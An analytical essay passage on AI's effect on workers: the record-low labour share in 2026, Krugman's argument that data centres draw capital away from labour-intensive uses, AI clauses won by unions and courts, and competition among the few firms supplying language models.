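Workers' pay can rise even when their share of output falls. Output per hour rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Suppose an hour's work produced 100 a year ago and the worker got 54. If output rises to 102.4 and her pay rises 0.7% to 54.4, she is a little better off, but her share has fallen from 54% to 53.1%.

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' share lower, at 49.6% of gross domestic income. If that holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. The two numbers are moving in the same direction, but they differ because gross domestic income covers the whole economy, including the rental value of people's own homes, and this measure counts none of a self-employed person's earnings as pay.

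Most of the decline happened before AI could have caused it. About seven of the ten points lost since 2000 were lost by 2018, four years before ChatGPT. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent productivity gains behind the split to a decade of ordinary automation, slower hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending. He says AI has so far only concentrated those gains further. Jacobin's *Profits Are Soaring. Workers' Share of Income Is Sinking* (2026) attributes the decline to workers losing power over decades, which also fits the timing.

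The drop of about a point during 2026 is harder to dismiss. From 2000 to 2018 the share fell by an average of only 0.4 points a year. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that it has now fallen by more than that in less than a year, while corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter alone. But quarterly figures are volatile and the Bureau revises them, and no study has yet separated the effect of AI on this fall from the effects of oil prices or weak hiring.

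Under a contract modeled on the 1950 Treaty of Detroit, with raises matching both prices and output per hour, pay would have risen about 6% in the past year. Someone on $30 an hour would have received about $1.80 more, and the average worker got 90 cents. Pay no longer follows output as it did in 1950. The past year looks more like Engels' pause, when British wages rose about a quarter as much as output per worker. The ratio of wage growth to output growth for the latest year is 0.7 to 2.4, or a little under a third. However, one year is weak evidence of a similar pause, which lasted six decades in Britain, and the ratio was negative in the second quarter.

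### Investment that employs few people

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) suggests that AI could hurt workers even if it never does their jobs, because data centres could draw investment away from uses that employ more people. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a typical large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Once running, it employs 50 to 150 people. The average American worker is backed by about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, so the same money spent elsewhere would support well over 10,000 jobs, about 100 times as many.

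If companies build data centres with capital that would otherwise have gone into houses, factories and warehouses, other employers have less equipment and fewer openings, so they bid less for workers and pay grows more slowly. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest technology companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres by 2032. Krugman calculates that this capital will employ around ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He predicts slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, rather than ten million unemployed (Krugman 2026, *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*).

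He credits the idea to David Ricardo, who decided late in life that machinery could harm workers. Something similar had happened earlier in English villages, when landlords turned ploughland over to sheep. One shepherd could tend fields that had kept a dozen ploughmen busy, and the landlord was better off.

Krugman's reasoning is sound but incomplete, and his figure of ten million is unreliable. His average of $700,000 a worker is so high that it must include houses and public buildings. Finished houses employ almost nobody, so diverting money from housebuilding, one of the sectors he thinks is losing out, destroys fewer lasting jobs than his average implies. The data-centre money also doesn't all come from other American projects. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached a rate of $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, against about $50 billion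 a year up to 2023. Where foreign lenders in effect finance those imports, the money isn't taken from American housebuilders, but it also creates few American manufacturing jobs.

For the moment, building data centres is supporting employment. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs in November 2026 and construction firms 8,000, helped by AI investment, while hotels, restaurants and leisure firms lost 31,000. Growth in jobs and pay outside the AI boom has slowed while total output has kept rising, as would happen if data centres were having the same effect as sheep farming. High interest rates, which are also slowing housebuilding, would produce much the same pattern, so the test will come when the construction crews finish and leave.

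### What unions and courts have won

The strongest contracts on AI address the risk that employers will use it to break strikes. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on requiring them to use AI, along with a rule that AI output does not count as original material. Without that rule, a studio could have generated a rough script and paid a writer the lower rewrite rate to fix it.

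In the summer of 2025, video game performers ended a strike that had lasted nearly a year. Their contract requires companies to get consent before making a digital copy of a performer, and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. The right to suspend consent gives performers some of the leverage that the Flint strikers had, because a company could otherwise use a stored copy of an actor's voice to keep producing performances.

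Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts closed the ports for three days in October 2024, without needing any new legal device. The contract they ratified in early 2025 raised wages by about 62% over six years and kept a ban on fully automated terminals. Like the workers who held GM's dies, they had leverage because the rest of the business depended on what they could shut down.

Courts have protected some workers without a union. In April 2026 a court in Hangzhou, in eastern China, publicised the case of a man whose employer had given much of his work to AI, offered him another post at a much lower salary, and dismissed him when he refused. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when circumstances have changed so much that it can't be carried out. The court held that choosing to use AI is a business decision and doesn't meet that test, so the dismissal was unlawful. The ruling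 resembles manorial custom at Battle Abbey, which protected people with an existing holding against new demands. It doesn't help people in their early twenties whom no one has hired, and the American payroll data suggest that most of the loss falls on them. A strict rule could also make firms warier of hiring them.

Office workers are far less organized. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that AI removes their jobs before they come to see themselves as a group with common interests, and notes that no major American technology company had a certified union until 2022. The article's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and writers and actors are counterexamples, although both had unions long before AI. It proposes that displaced workers own part of the capital that replaced them.

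In the 1940s union membership spread through whole industries, and non-union firms copied GM's terms to keep unions out. A similar effect today would mean AI clauses at non-union firms and rising union membership in occupations exposed to AI. American union membership was still only 10.0% in 2025, so the gains have stayed with workers who already had a union and whose employers could not easily do without them.

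### Standing and prospects

If Emerson was right about prestige, occupations that AI can do should be losing their appeal, and students should react early because they choose with the future in mind. American computing enrolments fell in autumn 2025 and again in autumn 2026. This fits his view, but some students may be avoiding a crowded field. The number of computing degrees had roughly doubled in the decade to 2022, and technology companies began laying people off that winter, before AI could do much programming.

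In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 52% of American workers said they were worried about how employers might use AI in future, and 36% felt hopeful. About a third expected AI to leave them with fewer job opportunities, and 6% expected more. These answers show fear about jobs, which is different from losing other people's respect. The engineer in the New Republic's article who now calls himself "more like an AI manager" seemed proud of the change.

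The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people how likely they would be to find another job within three months if they lost their current one. In December 2025 the average answer was about 43%, the lowest since the survey began in 2013. This roughly measures what workers believe their outside option is. The belief matters even if it is wrong, because someone who expects a long search will hesitate to refuse an offer. Workers' pessimism also helps explain weak pay growth at a time of low unemployment, although the survey doesn't show how much of that pessimism is about AI.

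So workers feel more dependent on the jobs they have, and fewer students are choosing the profession most exposed to AI. To show that the public now looks down on programmers, researchers would need to compare surveys of occupational prestige, like those sociologists have run since the 1940s, from before and after coding agents arrived.

### How few firms supply the machines

Leading AI models come from a small group of companies. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of what American businesses spent on access to language models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and based its estimate partly on a survey of about 500 companies, so the exact shares are somewhat doubtful. The $8.2 billion cost of a rival's first large data centre makes it plausible that the group is small.

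Yet these companies have not had a lord's power over prices. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (chunks of text) in about two years. It also found that open models, which anyone can download and run, had almost caught up with closed ones in a popular public ranking. A company that disliked its supplier's terms could switch to another capable model.

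In a separate Menlo survey from mid-2025, only 11% of companies had changed suppliers in the previous year, while two thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Open models' share of business use fell that year, even as the models improved. Companies may have stayed because moving was costly or because they were satisfied. Prices have fallen steeply while customers stayed, which points to competition. If lock-in were keeping prices up, as it did with toll-free numbers, they would have stayed high as costs fell. The price drop is weaker evidence about the newest and most capable models, which have fewer alternatives and whose owners can set the price.

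Cheap AI protects the companies that buy it, but each price cut also lowers the maximum pay for people whose work AI can do.
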